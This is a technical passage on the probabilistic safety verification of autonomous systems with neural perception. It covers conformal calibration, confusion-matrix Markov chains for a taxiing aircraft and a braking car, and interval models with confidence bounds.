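In these three studies, the test cases came from the same source as the calibration cases. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) tested a calibrated checker outside its calibration conditions in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. Their system is a version of the taxiing aircraft, and its checker is a classifier that flags camera images likely to lead the aircraft off the runway. They calibrated the classifier to catch 99.5% of dangerous images, using morning and night scenes from three airports, then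 tested it on evening scenes from those airports and two others. It caught 99.2% on average. At one of the new airports under clear skies, it caught 98.1%, so it missed 1.9%, almost four times the intended 0.5%. Adding images from the test conditions to the calibration data brought the average back to 99.5%. A *conformal shield*, which uses calibrated thresholds to override a system's actions, can itself cause a similar mismatch, because its overrides change the situations the system encounters next.

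### The price of a poor score

Luo and colleagues also showed that a checker can meet its miss-rate limit without being able to tell failures from successes. In a second experiment, a neural network estimated the probability that a robot arm would pick up an object successfully, and the system warned of likely failures. With the limit set at 5%, it missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms for 11% of good grasps. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. A random score is as likely to be high for a good grasp as for a bad one, so a threshold that catches 95% of failures also rejects 95% of successes.

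Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give a less extreme comparison in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* Their robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice, and it must not spill any. One model predicts spills from camera images alone, and the other also uses a touch sensor on the robot's finger, which helps reveal whether the bottle is full. The researchers calibrated both on 50 spills, with a target of 12%. The camera-only model often gave a low probability to pours that ended in a spill, so its threshold had to be much lower. The robot stopped at a predicted spill probability of 2% with that model and 24% with the model that also used touch.

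With a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14% of 50 trials under either model, which is compatible with the target given so few trials. With an empty bottle, pouring was harmless, but the model with the touch sensor still blocked it in 40% of trials, and the model without the sensor blocked it in 82%. Calibration had made the two models about equally safe, but the poorer model, without the sensor, had to block more harmless pours to reach that level.

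It therefore makes sense to choose between calibrated checkers by their false alarms, but doing so can weaken the guarantee. Suppose developers calibrate three scores on the same 99 violations and keep the one with the fewest false alarms. They will tend to pick a score whose threshold came out too high by chance, which also makes it miss more violations. With the umbrella algorithm, they can correct for this by dividing δ by three, which lowers k from 2 to 1 at a 5% limit and 95% overall confidence. Or they can choose the score first and then calibrate it on new violations. The guarantee no longer holds if an operator raises the threshold by hand to reduce false alarms.

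## Confusion matrices inside probabilistic model checking

A conformal threshold limits how often a checker misses a violation, but the harm from a miss in a moving car or aircraft depends on how the rest of the system reacts. An analyst can account for this by modeling the whole system as a Markov chain whose probabilities come from the checker's confusion matrix, as in the model of the taxiing aircraft.

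### Building the Markov chain

The construction has four steps.

1. Divide the world into finitely many states, for example the car's position and speed together with what is really on the pavement.
2. Divide each count in the confusion matrix by the number of test cases in its true class. The results are the probabilities P(y | x) that the network reports y when the truth is x.
3. For each state s and each possible report y, look up what the controller would do and which state s′ would follow.
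4. Give the resulting Markov chain to a model checker such as PRISM or Storm, which computes the probability of reaching a failure.

The third step produces the transition probabilities:

p(s, s′) = Σ P(y | x), summed over all reports y that take the system from s to s′.

The model separates harmless errors from dangerous ones by whether they change what the car does. If two different reports both make the car brake, the model adds their probabilities, so confusing one with the other has no effect at that step.

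Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that the size of the probability table standing in for the camera and the network depends on the number of possible outputs, not on the number of parameters in the network. An analyst needs only the network's answers on labelled images, not access to its internals.

### A car and a pedestrian

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) applies this to a car on a road of 65 cells. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is standing beside cell 57, and must not stop there otherwise. In either case, it must not stop before cell 56. Its speed, in cells per step, can change by at most one at each step.

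At every step the detector reports "pedestrian", "other object" or "empty", and the controller treats the latest report as true. After "pedestrian" it brakes to stop in cell 56. After "other object" it slows to a speed of 1 and continues, and after "empty" it accelerates to its top speed. What is actually on the pavement doesn't change during the run.

In an invented confusion matrix, the detector reports a real pedestrian as "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, as "other object" with probability 2/15 and as "empty" with probability 3/15. Suppose the car starts in cell 1 at its top speed of 10. Braking at every step takes it 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, exactly to cell 56, so it has no room for a mistake. For the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "other object" makes it brake. At the last step only "pedestrian" does, because "other object" would keep it moving at speed 1. The probability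 of stopping correctly is therefore

(12/15)⁹ · (10/15) ≈ 0.089.

(Badithela and colleagues print 0.895, with the decimal point one place off.) With a top speed of 1, only the report just before the stop matters, and the detector succeeds with probability 10/15, or 67%. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but the car's chance of failure is 33% in one and 91% in the other.

### Why higher recall need not make the car safer

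Developers of self-driving cars often prioritise pedestrian recall, the share of pedestrians that the detector reports as pedestrians. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter that builds on the 2021 paper, warns that maximising this recall might not make the whole system safer.

One reason is that a detector tuned to find more pedestrians usually also sees more pedestrians who aren't there. Badithela and colleagues varied recall r and precision p together and derived the other entries of the matrix from them. In their formula, the probability of a false "pedestrian" report when the pavement holds some other object, or nothing, is r(1/p − 1)/2. For a car with a top speed of 1, two such detectors compare as follows:

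| | Recall 60%, precision 90% | Recall 90%, precision 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Stops when there is a pedestrian | 60% | 90% |
| Stops when there is none | 3% | 30% |
| Breaks a requirement, if 10% of runs have a pedestrian | 7% | 28% |
| Breaks a requirement, if 50% of runs have a pedestrian | 22% | 20% |

The second detector is the better choice only if pedestrians are present in more than about 47% of runs. This result depends on counting a needless stop and driving past a pedestrian as equal failures. In the 2021 simulations, higher recall made the car more likely to stop when a pedestrian was there. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022) therefore describes the result as a trade-off between safety requirements. A developer who considers hitting a pedestrian a thousand times worse than a needless stop would probably still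 choose high recall.

However, the same model also shows that higher recall can be worse for the pedestrian. Recall leaves out how the detector labels the pedestrians it misses, and the controller reacts differently to different labels. These are three detectors on the car that starts at speed 10:

| Reports "pedestrian" | Reports "other object" | Reports "empty" | Car stops correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
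| 67% | 13% | 20% | 9% |
| 67% | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 11% |

The third detector has the highest recall, but the car is about six times as likely to stop with the second. When the second detector fails to recognize a pedestrian, it still reports an object, so the car slows down. Analyzing the full confusion matrix together with the controller ranks these detectors correctly, which recall alone would not.

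### Matrices for distances and for statements

A single matrix averages over near and distant pedestrians, although the car's decisions depend on distance. It also counts every missed pedestrian, although a car needs to detect only one pedestrian in a group to know it has to stop. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) therefore proposes two changes. The first is to use a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance, so that the Markov chain uses the error rates for the car's current position. The second is to replace object classes with propositions such as "there is a pedestrian" and "there is another obstacle". Each image then has one true combination of propositions and one reported combination.

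On 85 driving scenes from nuScenes, the camera-based detector YOLOv3 found 31 of the 152 pedestrians within 10 metres, or 20%. Counted by proposition, it correctly reported "pedestrian" in 22 of the 81 cases where pedestrians were the only objects in that range, or 27%. The car's probability of meeting its requirements was about 20% at a top speed of 1, and lower at higher speeds. Using a separate confusion matrix for each distance roughly doubled that probability at low speeds. The detector was weak for this purpose because its developers had trained it on different images. The model also omits tracking, which a real car would use to keep track of a pedestrian it had detected a moment ago.

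The thesis chapter repeats the analysis with PointPillars, a stronger detector that uses laser measurements (LiDAR) and was trained for nuScenes. Its pedestrian recall hardly depends on distance: 64% within 10 metres, 66% from 11 to 20, 62% from 21 to 30 and 60% from 31 to 40. The definition of a correct report matters more. When pedestrians are the only objects within 10 metres, the detector gives exactly the right combination of propositions in 72% of cases. But a laser scanner scans in every direction, so a pedestrian detected behind the car counts as a success even if the detector misses another one in front. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* corrects this by dividing each band into patches about as wide as a car (2.5 metres) and evaluating each patch separately, which lowers the figure to 65%. The choice of labels can make a guarantee too optimistic as well as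 too pessimistic, and the right choice depends on what the planner uses.

The calculation also works in reverse, from a target for the car to a requirement for the detector. In one of the chapter's examples, the car must behave correctly toward a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, between 1 and 10 units. Sampling many confusion matrices gives a lower limit on that probability of 1.58t − 0.622, where t is the detector's recall for pedestrians. This limit meets the target when t ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d. At a distance of 1 unit, the detector must find about 96% of pedestrians to give the car at least an 89% chance of behaving correctly. The chapter acknowledges that its satisfaction probabilities are far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ often expected of such systems.

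### Splitting the matrix with checks on the network

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that designs a controller instead of analysing an existing one. A controller can do better if it knows when to trust the network, so DeepDECS runs one or more quick checks on every input. One check tests whether the network's confidence, after an adjustment that makes it more realistic, is at least 0.8. Another tests whether the network would give the same answer for every input within a small distance of the actual one. Each combination of check results gets its own confusion matrix, so n checks produce 2ⁿ matrices.

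The main example is a robot that travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two machines are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go on or to wait and look again. The test data contain 49,000 cases, of which 28,843 pass the confidence check.

| | Warns of collision | Gives the all-clear |
|---|---|---|
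| On collision course, check passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| On collision course, check failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| Not on collision course, check passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| Not on collision course, check failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

When the check fails, the network gives a false warning in half of the harmless cases, compared with 5% when it passes. The Markov chain needs the joint probability of the network's report and the check result, given whether the case is really a collision. For a missed collision with the check passed, this is 180 divided by all 5,621 collision cases, or 3.2%. A worked example in the paper divides by only the 2,482 collision cases that passed the check, which gives a miss rate of 7% among those cases. To use that figure, the Markov chain would also need the probability that a collision case passes the check.

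In the robot's model, the other machine is nearby with probability 0.8 and, if so, is on a collision course with probability 0.25. Combining the second figure with the counts gives the danger behind each type of report:

| Report | Chance that the robot is on a collision course |
|---|---|
| Warning, check passed | 82% |
| Warning, check failed | 46% |
| All-clear, check failed | 10% |
| All-clear, check passed | 2% |

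Without the check, the controller could distinguish only warnings (57%) from all-clears (4%). If each new look is independent of the last, a robot that waits after every warning and goes on after every all-clear collides at 2.8% of waypoints and waits an average of 0.5 times per waypoint. If it also waits after an all-clear with a failed check, collisions fall to 1.2% and waits rise to 0.8 per waypoint. A controller without the check could reach 1.2% only by ignoring most all-clears at random, and would then wait about 2.5 times per waypoint.

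DeepDECS searches for such controllers automatically. An engineer first writes a Markov chain for the system with perfect perception, which Calinescu and colleagues say takes a few hours for a small or medium-sized system. Their software then inserts the confusion matrices. With one check, the unknowns are four probabilities of waiting, one for each type of report. Trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives 14,641 controllers, and PRISM computes the collision probability and travel time for each. The method discards controllers that complete the journey without a collision less than 90% of the time. From the rest, it keeps those that no other controller beats on both safety and speed.

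Using both checks gave the best trade-offs and using neither gave the worst, though even the best were not as good as with perfect perception. The researchers also designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. The collision probabilities and travel times predicted for these controllers usually differed from the actual values. In a second case study, on self-driving cars that may hand control back to the driver, a network sorts drivers into three classes using data from a study with human participants. The controller then balances risk against annoying the driver.

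Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check can never make the best available controller worse, because a controller can always ignore it. Even a check that is usually wrong can help, since a controller can do the opposite of what the check indicates. The proof treats the probabilities in the matrices as exact, but they are estimated from test cases, and each added check divides the same cases among more matrices. The 3.2% here is already based on just 180 cases. With many checks, some entries would be based on a handful, and the search would tend to favour controllers whose entries look good by chance.

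### The taxiing aircraft worked by hand

For the taxiing aircraft, the full calculation is small enough to follow by hand for two steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested TaxiNet on 11,108 images and sorted its heading estimates into three classes. The counts, with the probabilities they produce, are:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
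| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

A second matrix covers five positions: centre, left, far left, right and far right. When the aircraft is on the centre line, TaxiNet outputs "centre" with probability 0.842, "left" with 0.010 and "right" with 0.148.

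The controller steers back toward the line. It turns right if the aircraft's estimated position is centre and its estimated heading is left, or if the estimated position is left and the estimated heading is straight or left. It turns left in the mirror-image cases and otherwise goes straight. In the model, a right turn from the centre takes the aircraft to the "right" position with a "right" heading. Another right turn would take the heading past the 35-degree limit, which is a failure.

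The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, so any turn at the first decision is a mistake. The probability of a right turn is

0.842 · 0.304 + 0.010 · (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266.

The probability of a left turn is 0.121 by the same method, and the aircraft goes straight with probability 0.614. No heading failure is possible yet.

Suppose the aircraft has turned right. It is now right of the line, where TaxiNet reports "centre" with probability 0.339 and "left" with 0.001, and it points right. For the controller to turn right again, TaxiNet must report either "centre" with a left heading, or "left" with a straight or left heading. The probability is

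0.339 · 0.107 + 0.001 · (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.037.

The probability of a heading failure at the second decision is therefore 0.266 · 0.037, or 0.98%. The route through a left turn adds almost nothing, because TaxiNet recognises a left heading 96% of the time. Leaving the taxiway takes at least three decisions in this model.

TaxiNet's heading estimates fall into the correct class for 70% of the images, but this 1% cannot be derived from that figure alone. Nearly all of it comes from one cell of the table, the 211 images in which TaxiNet mistakes an aircraft pointing right for one pointing left. Halving that number would almost halve the probability of failure at the second decision. TaxiNet more often mistakes an aircraft pointing right for one pointing straight (744 images), but that error rarely leads to a second right turn.

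The number of paths grows quickly with the length of the run, but a model checker handles them easily. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway for a model with a time limit of 30 steps.

### A guard that rejects doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a *runtime guard*, a check that rejects an image when TaxiNet is likely to be wrong about it. They built it from a separate set of 5,554 images. For each image, they recorded the values in the network's last hidden layers and whether its estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. A decision-tree program then found rules that identify the errors. One rule covered 755 images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them. The guard rejects any image that matches one of the more widely applicable rules.

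Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the guard. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. The new confusion matrices use only the images that pass. Repeating the hand calculation with them gives:

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken right turn at the first decision | 26.6% | 23.7% |
| Second right turn, given the first | 3.7% | 1.8% |
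| Heading failure at the second decision | 0.98% | 0.43% |

Most of the gain comes from the critical cell. With the guard, TaxiNet reports 4.8% of images of an aircraft pointing right as pointing left, down from 10.7%. The guard doesn't improve every row. When the aircraft is right of the line, TaxiNet's position estimates are correct for 62.8% of the images that pass, compared with 65.8% of all images. The model includes this drop, which overall accuracy would hide.

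The guard also introduces a new way to fail, because the system may give up after ten rejections in a row. The model gives each image a 17.9% chance of rejection and treats the images as independent, so the modeled probability of giving up is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But the pictures are taken moments apart, and if fog or a dirty lens caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine as well. The true probability of giving up could be thousands of times higher. The second-step figure of 0.43% assumes that the system never gives up.

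### Assumptions behind the aircraft's numbers

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images is fixed and that the test images for each true state are representative and independent draws. This is more demanding than requiring the test set to be representative overall. For example, the hand calculation uses TaxiNet's heading errors on all 1,972 images in which the aircraft points right, but applies them to an aircraft that is also right of the line. If TaxiNet confuses headings more often when the aircraft is in that position, the figure of 0.107 is too low.

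Each decision in the Markov chain also uses a fresh draw from the matrix, so the model leaves out errors that persist from one image to the next. The model also treats the estimated probabilities as exact, including the zeros. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but this shows only that the probability is below about 0.14%, using the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence. Confidence intervals for the matrix entries can account for this uncertainty.

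The model also treats errors in heading and position as independent, which Păsăreanu and colleagues describe as a simplification. The hand calculation relies on this assumption whenever it multiplies a position probability by a heading probability. But both estimates come from the same picture, so the same flaw in the picture may cause both errors. If the two errors coincided as often as the separate matrices allow, the probability of a heading failure at the second decision would be about 3.4% instead of 0.98%. If the dangerous combinations never occurred, it would be zero. A single matrix for pairs of position and heading would show how often the errors coincide, as the researchers note. It would have 15 true states instead of five and three, so each row would be estimated from fewer images.

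## Replacing measured rates with intervals

A model checker's exact answer is only as accurate as the transition probabilities put into it. The taxiing model, for example, uses 10.7% as the true rate at which TaxiNet mistakes a right heading for a left one, but a 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 9% to 12%.

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) warn in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that such errors can accumulate along a run. The car approaching a pedestrian at a speed of 10 stops correctly in 9% of runs, mainly because it needs nine braking reports in a row, each with a probability of 80%. If that probability were really 75%, the car would stop correctly in 5% of runs, and if it were 85%, in 15%.

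An *interval Markov chain* gives each transition a lower and an upper limit instead of a single probability. An *interval Markov decision process* does the same for a model with choices. Either one represents every ordinary model whose probabilities lie within the limits, and a model checker computes the highest and lowest failure probability among them. PRISM users write an interval such as [0.05, 0.15] in place of a single probability, according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024).

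### The worst case within the intervals

In an ordinary Markov chain, the failure probability x(s) of a state is the average of its successors' failure probabilities, weighted by the transition probabilities. With intervals, the worst case is

x(s) = max Σ p(s, s′) · x(s′),

where the maximum is over all probabilities that lie within their intervals and add up to 1. The program can find it by sorting. It first gives every successor its lower limit, then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous successor and filling each one up to its upper limit.

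Suppose the taxiing aircraft is right of the centre line and pointing right, but TaxiNet has classified its position as on the line. If TaxiNet classifies the heading as left, the controller turns further right and the aircraft exceeds its heading limit. If it classifies the heading as straight, the aircraft drifts further from the line. If it classifies the heading as right, the controller corrects the heading. The intervals below come from the 1,972 test images of an aircraft pointing right, each at 99.85% confidence.

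| Reported heading | Measured | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 11% | 9–13% | 13% |
| Straight | 38% | 34–41% | 39% |
| Right | 52% | 48–55% | 48% |

The lower limits add up to 91%. Of the remaining 9 points, 4 go to "left", which brings it to its upper limit, and the other 5 go to "straight". *Robust value iteration* repeats this step for every state until the values settle. Assigning the points in the reverse order gives the best case.

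This calculation allows the worst-case probabilities to differ from state to state, even when several states share the same unknown rate. The resulting bound is still valid but can be looser than necessary. Suilen and colleagues also discuss whether the unknown probabilities in a given state can change each time the system returns to it. For interval models, the worst-case probability of reaching a failure is the same either way.

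### Dividing the permitted error

The limits on the system hold if every interval contains its true rate. An interval at 95% confidence misses the true rate in up to 5% of test sets, so with 50 such intervals, at least one miss would be likely. The probability of at least one miss is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities (the *union bound*). To get 95% overall confidence with 50 intervals, the analyst therefore allows each a 0.1% chance of a miss and builds it at 99.9%. This makes each interval about 1.7 times as wide as at 95%.

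TaxiNet's two confusion matrices have 34 entries, so each interval needs a confidence level of 99.85%. The earlier hand calculation gave a 0.98% probability of a heading failure at the second decision. Repeating it with the intervals gives a range of roughly 0.7% to 1.5%. The calculation still assumes that errors in position and heading are independent.

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes ways to get narrower intervals from the same data. One is to replace Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare errors, with the Clopper–Pearson interval. A state with only two successors also needs just one interval, because the second probability is one minus the first. Some transitions need no interval because they can't affect the property being checked. Together, these changes reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

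They also replace the union bound with a product when the estimates for different states are independent, but this gains very little. For 50 independent estimates, each would need 99.8975% confidence instead of 99.9%. TaxiNet's position and heading matrices come from the same images, so their errors may be related, and the union bound is valid even if they are.

All these intervals assume that the analyst fixed the number of test cases in advance. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest adding more data if the intervals turn out too wide, which is sensible but can break the guarantee. An analyst who keeps collecting data until the result looks good has many chances to stop when the interval happens to be wrong. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this flaw in six of seven earlier methods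 that alternate between sampling and checking. Their remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however long the series runs, so the analyst can stop at any time. Their software needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method.

Errors that never occurred in the test create a further difficulty. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one, so the interval for that error runs from zero to 0.34% at 99.85% confidence. Standard algorithms for interval models require each transition to be either impossible or above some positive lower limit, because the difference between zero and a tiny probability can decide what happens in an unlimited run. A coin that has shown only tails will eventually show heads if heads has any chance, and Kueffner and colleagues note that no finite number of tosses can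 settle whether it does. For a run of limited length, a small upper limit on the error is enough.

### The taxiing aircraft and the tool FACT

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the taxiing aircraft's failure probability. The user gives FACT a Markov chain with a symbol in place of each unknown probability, the property to check, the confusion-matrix counts and a confidence level. FACT derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of the symbols. It then computes confidence intervals for the unknown probabilities and searches within them for the formula's smallest and largest values.

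Both stages become slow as the model grows. With a limit of two hours, the researchers could not get beyond a horizon of four steps, whereas PRISM had handled 30 steps almost instantly with the point estimates. Even four steps were possible only after they removed every transition with a count of zero. In one comparison, removing these transitions shortened the calculation from 141 seconds to 6 and hardly changed the interval. Removing them could change the interval more over a longer run, which gives a rare error more chances to occur.

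FACT also produced irregular intervals for the tiny probability that the guarded system gives up after repeated rejections. Contrary to expectation, they did not widen steadily as the confidence level rose. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation software could not handle such small numbers. For the other two properties, the runtime guard narrowed the intervals and lowered the failure probabilities.

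The intervals must also be narrow enough to confirm or refute the requirement. According to *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021), few observations or a high confidence level can produce an interval that contains the required limit, which leaves the analysis inconclusive.

Later tools have addressed the speed problem in two ways. *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (2021) keeps the algebraic approach but splits the model into fragments and derives a formula for each. Păsăreanu and colleagues considered this technique, called fPMC, but found it not yet mature enough for their models. Interval model checking needs no formula, since each step only has to sort a few successors. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents a program that runs this calculation in parallel on graphics processors, and reports speeds 50 to 200 times those of existing tools.

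A tool that is fast on one set of models may fail on another. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that IntervalMDP.jl ran out of memory while loading every model used for a comparison with PRISM. The paper's own tool guarantees the accuracy of its numerical answer, but PRISM does not for these models. The guarantee matters for a safety claim because iteration that stops too early can understate the probability of failure.

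In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found a way to analyse much longer runs of the taxiing aircraft, and used separate confusion matrices for bright and dark images. TaxiNet's heading estimates are 91% accurate in bright light and 54% in the dark, so separate matrices make the model more realistic. However, the matrices again contain point estimates, and because the images are split, each estimate is based on fewer of them.

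### Bins of distance

A confidence interval for a confusion-matrix entry covers only the average rate over the test images for that entry. If one entry groups together a range of situations, such as all distances between 30 and 40 metres, the true rate at 40 metres may lie far outside the interval. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) deals with both the variation within an entry and the sampling error.

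The example is a car with an automatic braking system approaching a stationary obstacle. At each step, a detector reports either an obstacle or nothing. If it reports an obstacle, the controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking, depending on the car's speed and distance from the obstacle. If it reports nothing, the car doesn't brake. The car must stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

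The method has three steps:

1. Divide the distances into bins.
2. For each bin, count how often the detector found the obstacle and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval. With |S| bins and a permitted overall error of α, each interval has a confidence level of 1 − α/|S|.
3. Fit a smooth S-shaped curve (a *logistic regression*) to all the data, giving the estimated detection probability at each distance. Let d be the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values within a bin. Lower the bottom of that bin's interval by d and raise the top by d.

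A model checker then combines these intervals with a model of the car's movement and controller. That model also divides distance and speed into cells. A real car may move from one cell into any of several others, depending on where in the cell it starts, so the model includes all these moves and the model checker uses the worst one.

Narrower bins reduce how much the detection probability varies within each bin, but they contain fewer images, so the sampling error grows. The union bound adds to this error because each interval must have higher confidence as the number of bins increases. The table shows this trade-off for the curve that Cleaveland and colleagues used in a synthetic test, in which the detection probability at distance x is 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))). The figures are for 5,000 images spread evenly over 50 metres, 95% overall confidence, and a bin centred on 35 metres in which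 the detector finds the obstacle half the time.

| Bin width | Images per bin | Interval before widening | Interval after widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | 46–54% | 21–79% |
| 5 m | 500 | 44–56% | 31–69% |
| 2.5 m | 250 | 40–60% | 34–66% |
| 1 m | 100 | 34–66% | 31–69% |
| 0.5 m | 50 | 26–74% | 25–75% |

The best bin width here is about 2.5 metres, and even that leaves a range of 32 points. The range for the whole run can be wider because the car needs several detections to stop in time. A bound such as "the car crashes in between 5% and 95% of runs" would be correct but useless. More images would allow narrower bins and tighter bounds, but the extra bins would make the model larger and slower to check.

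### The theorem and its assumption

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α over the data, the car's true probability of avoiding a collision lies between the lowest and highest values that the model checker computes. The theorem as printed omits the 1 − α probability, but the proof depends on it, and the conference version, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), describes the model as conservative "with a user-specified probability".

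If every interval contains the detector's true rates at all distances in its bin, and the model of the car's movement and controller covers everything the real car can do, then the interval model includes the real system's behaviour. The union bound limits the probability that any interval fails to contain the true rates.

However, the theorem also assumes that the fitted curve changes within each bin at least as much as the true detection probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues write that this assumption "has been largely upheld" in their case studies, but they leave its theory to future work. It could fail if the detector had a weak spot at a particular distance. Suppose detection drops from 90% to 60% around 22 metres and recovers by 24. A logistic curve in distance can only rise or only fall, so it would smooth over the dip, and the interval for a bin from 20 to 25 metres might be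 widened by only a few percentage points. Collecting more images at the same bin width would not help, because the interval would close in on the bin's average. Narrower bins would make the dip visible in the counts.

When the assumption does hold, widening by the full d is often more than necessary. If detection changes steadily and the images are spread evenly, the bin's average is near the middle of the range, and half of d on each side would be enough. In the synthetic test, 70% of the widening still produced a range that contained the true safety probability. A proof still requires the full d because the images may cluster at one end of the bin.

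### The braking test in CARLA

Cleaveland and colleagues then tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and a version of the YOLO11 network as the detector. To measure the detector, they drove toward the obstacle 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away, which produced 181,000 detector verdicts with known distances. To estimate the true probability of a safe run, they ran the braking system another 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which puts the probability of a safe run between 30% and 38% at 95% confidence.

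They compared four ways of building the detector model, over a range of bin widths:

| Detector model | Did its range contain the true safety probability? |
|---|---|
| Measured rates without intervals | Never |
| Confidence intervals without widening | Only with small bins |
| Confidence band of the fitted curve alone | Not with small bins |
| Confidence intervals with widening | At every bin width |

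The first model also gives a range, because the model of the car's movement includes several possible next cells. Its failure shows that even many measured rates can give a wrong answer for the system. The third model did almost perfectly in the synthetic test, where the true detection probability followed exactly the kind of curve the researchers fitted. It did worse with YOLO11, whose detection probability doesn't follow such a curve.

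This is good evidence that intervals and widening are both necessary, but weak evidence for the stated confidence level. All the bin widths use the same detector data and the same 500 test runs, so their successes are not independent. Checking a 95% guarantee would require repeating the data collection many times. The tested system also usually crashes, so the test doesn't show whether the bounds would be tight enough to certify a good one.

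The 181,000 verdicts are not independent either. They come from 500 runs, with about ten images per second, so a 5-metre bin contains eight or nine images from each run. If the detector gave the same verdict on all of a run's images within a bin, the bin would contain 500 independent cases instead of about 4,300, and its interval before widening should be about three times as wide. Cleaveland and colleagues don't discuss this. Using one randomly chosen image per run in each bin would avoid the problem but would make the intervals wider.

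### Two probabilities in one claim

The final claim contains one probability inside another. For the taxiing aircraft, it would read: "With probability at least 95% over the draw of the test images, our procedure yields a correct upper limit on the probability of a heading failure at the second decision. The limit it yielded is 1.5%." In general, with β for the limit that the procedure computes from the data,

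P_data( P_run(failure) ≤ β ) ≥ 1 − α.

The outer probability is over the test data, and the inner one is over runs of the system. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) state their guarantee in the same form. With a given confidence in the dataset, the chance of a safe run is at least 1 − β. This guarantee applies to the environment that produced the data, and they use a separate test to judge whether the intervals still fit a new environment.

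More test images can lower β toward the system's true failure probability, but going below that requires a better detector or controller. The 5% covers only bad luck in sampling, not the possibility that the images were unrepresentative, that the fitted curve missed a weak spot, or that errors persist from one image to the next.

Someone who needs a single number can add α and β. Before anyone draws the test images, the probability that the procedure gives a wrong limit or that a later run fails despite a correct limit of β is at most α + β. With α = 5% and β = 1.5%, the total is 6.5%, and most of it comes from α. A higher confidence level is therefore worthwhile, because it lowers α and raises β only slightly. Raising the overall confidence for TaxiNet's 34 entries from 95% to 99.9% makes each interval about 30% wider. The limit on the heading failure rises from 1.5% to about 1.8%, but the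 total falls to about 1.9%.

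## From one decision to a whole run

A confusion matrix gives error rates for single decisions, but a run contains many decisions. A taxiing aircraft keeps acting on new images, and a filter judges every answer in a conversation. The probability that a whole run fails also depends on how the errors within it are related.

### One hundred decisions

Suppose a system makes 100 decisions in a run, each is wrong with probability 1%, and a single error causes a failure. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

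1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The union bound, which holds for any kind of dependence, gives an upper bound of 100% on the chance of at least one error in a run. At the other extreme, if something that lasts for the whole run, such as a dirty lens, caused every error, then every decision would be wrong in 1% of runs and the rest would have no errors.

| How the errors fall | Runs with at least one error | Errors in an affected run |
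|---|---|---|
| Exactly one in every run | 100% | 1 |
| Independently | 63% | 1.6 on average |
| All together | 1% | 100 |

All three systems average one error per run, and a test on single decisions would measure the same 1% error rate for each. From that rate alone, we can conclude only that between 1% and 100% of runs fail.

The union bound is tighter when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.001% per decision, it limits the chance of any error in 100 decisions to 0.1%, and assuming independence gives almost exactly the same figure. An analyst can then use the union bound and ignore dependence between errors, but has to show a much lower error rate per decision.

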